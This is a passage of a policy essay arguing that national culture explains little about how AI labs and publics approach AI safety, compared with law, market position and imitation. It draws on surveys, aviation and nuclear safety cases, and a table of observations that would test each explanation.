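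Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes results from an Ipsos survey of the general public, which covered about 23,000 adults in 30 countries. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI products, and fewer than half in each country said the products made them nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous.

The cultural claim fits China's enthusiasm for AI but not Indonesia's. Most Indonesians are Muslim, and Islam, like Christianity, has a day of judgment. If a religious tradition of apocalypse made people fear AI, Indonesians' views should be closer to Americans'. China and Indonesia have both had decades of rapid growth in which new technology arrived along with higher incomes, which seems a simpler reason for their enthusiasm.

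Trust in government does not follow cultural lines either. The survey asked whether people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly.

| Country | Trust their government to regulate AI |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% |
| Indonesia | 76% |
| India | 65% |
| Average for all countries surveyed | 54% |
| Germany | 49% |
| South Korea | 46% |
| Great Britain | 39% |
| Japan | 32% |
| United States | 31% |

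Japan and Singapore are 49 points apart, although both have strong historical ties to Chinese thought, and Japan is one point from the United States. In a separate survey by Ipsos and Google, very few respondents in Japan were "extremely excited" about AI companions, compared with more than 20% in Nigeria, India and the United Arab Emirates. This fits poorly with the idea that East Asian traditions make people want to befriend machines.

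Views on AI can differ more within a country than between countries. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, 73% of American AI experts thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of American adults.

### National culture in aviation and nuclear power

For decades, researchers who study older dangerous technologies have looked for effects of national culture. Ashleigh Merritt's *Culture in the Cockpit* (2000) surveyed 9,400 male airline pilots in 19 countries. The pilots had very similar training and aircraft, but they differed by country in attitudes such as how readily they accepted a superior's authority. A junior pilot who will not contradict a captain may let a mistake go uncorrected.

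A country's attitudes are distinct from its crash record, which can change much faster than its culture. Korean Air had a series of fatal accidents in the 1980s and 1990s, and some commentators blamed Korean deference to seniority. The airline then brought in outside managers, changed its training and made English the language of the cockpit. It went the next two decades without a passenger death in a crash. Culture may have contributed to the accidents, but changes in management were enough to solve the problem without Korean culture having to change.

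The 2011 Fukushima disaster led to a similar argument. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the Japanese parliament's investigation, blamed Japanese habits such as "reflexive obedience". But another Japanese nuclear plant, Onagawa, was closer to the earthquake and faced a tsunami of about the same height. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it on higher ground, and its reactors shut down safely. Airi Ryu and Najmedin Meshkati, who compared the two plants in 2014, attributed the difference largely to their operators' safety cultures.

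National culture cannot explain differences in safety between AI companies in the same country, let alone between two models from the same company. Anthropic and xAI are both American, but their safety practices have little in common. Two of Alibaba's models differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks.

### Rapid change and national uniformity

Centuries-old traditions also cannot easily explain changes that happened within about a year. Concordia AI counted about 36 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Two monthly counts are too few to establish a trend, but they fit the other signs of growing interest. In India, the share of people who said AI products make them nervous rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other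 country surveyed, according to Stanford HAI.

Defenders of the cultural account can reasonably reply that culture sets a starting point and events move people away from it. But in that case, most of the explanation lies in the events.

American politics also complicates explanations based on national culture. Before meeting Xi in September 2026, Donald Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, SCSP reports. He also called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy". The heads of several American laboratories disagreed with this position, so the division followed jobs and interests rather than nationality.

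Institutions can also produce attitudes that look cultural. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. This view might come from philosophy, but they also work for a state that can order a company to withdraw a product. Lian Jye Su of Omdia thinks this authority could help China respond to an AI disaster better than the United States. Officials with that much power have a practical reason to think AI is governable, and may be overconfident for the same reason.

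Culture probably has some influence on what people want from AI and how they talk about it. But it is the weakest of the four explanations for how frontier laboratories behave, because it gets the direction of researchers' fears wrong and does not explain the differences between companies. Law explains the content of Chinese tests, market position helps to explain open release, and imitation explains why safety documents look so similar. None of these three rules out a role for beliefs, particularly in determining which company moves first.

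### Observations that would separate the explanations

Most of the evidence so far fits more than one explanation because laws tightened and competition and alarm both increased in 2026. Better evidence would come from cases where only one of these factors changes, or where two explanations predict different outcomes. The table includes belief as a fifth explanation.

| Observation | Would support | Would count against |
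|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies start testing for weapons and loss of control only when filing requires it, and all start at once | Law | Belief, culture |
| Mistral's published testing improves sharply once the EU enforces its rules, with no change in its leaders' views | Law | Belief |
| A Chinese company takes the lead in ability and begins to hold back models before any new rule | Market position | Law |
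| American open-weight models come with as little safety testing as Chinese ones of similar ability | Market position | Culture |
| Chinese companies with many foreign customers publish reports, while equally capable ones without them do not | Market position | Culture, belief |
| System cards become nearly identical across companies, but bad results never delay a release | Decoupling and imitation | Belief |
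| Laboratories in Japan, South Korea and Singapore behave like Chinese ones despite different laws and markets | Culture | Law, market position |
| Chinese and American staff at the same laboratory want very different safeguards, even after years of working together | Culture | Imitation |
| A laboratory's staff become more worried and it then accepts a costly delay, while its rivals and the law stay the same | Belief | All the others |
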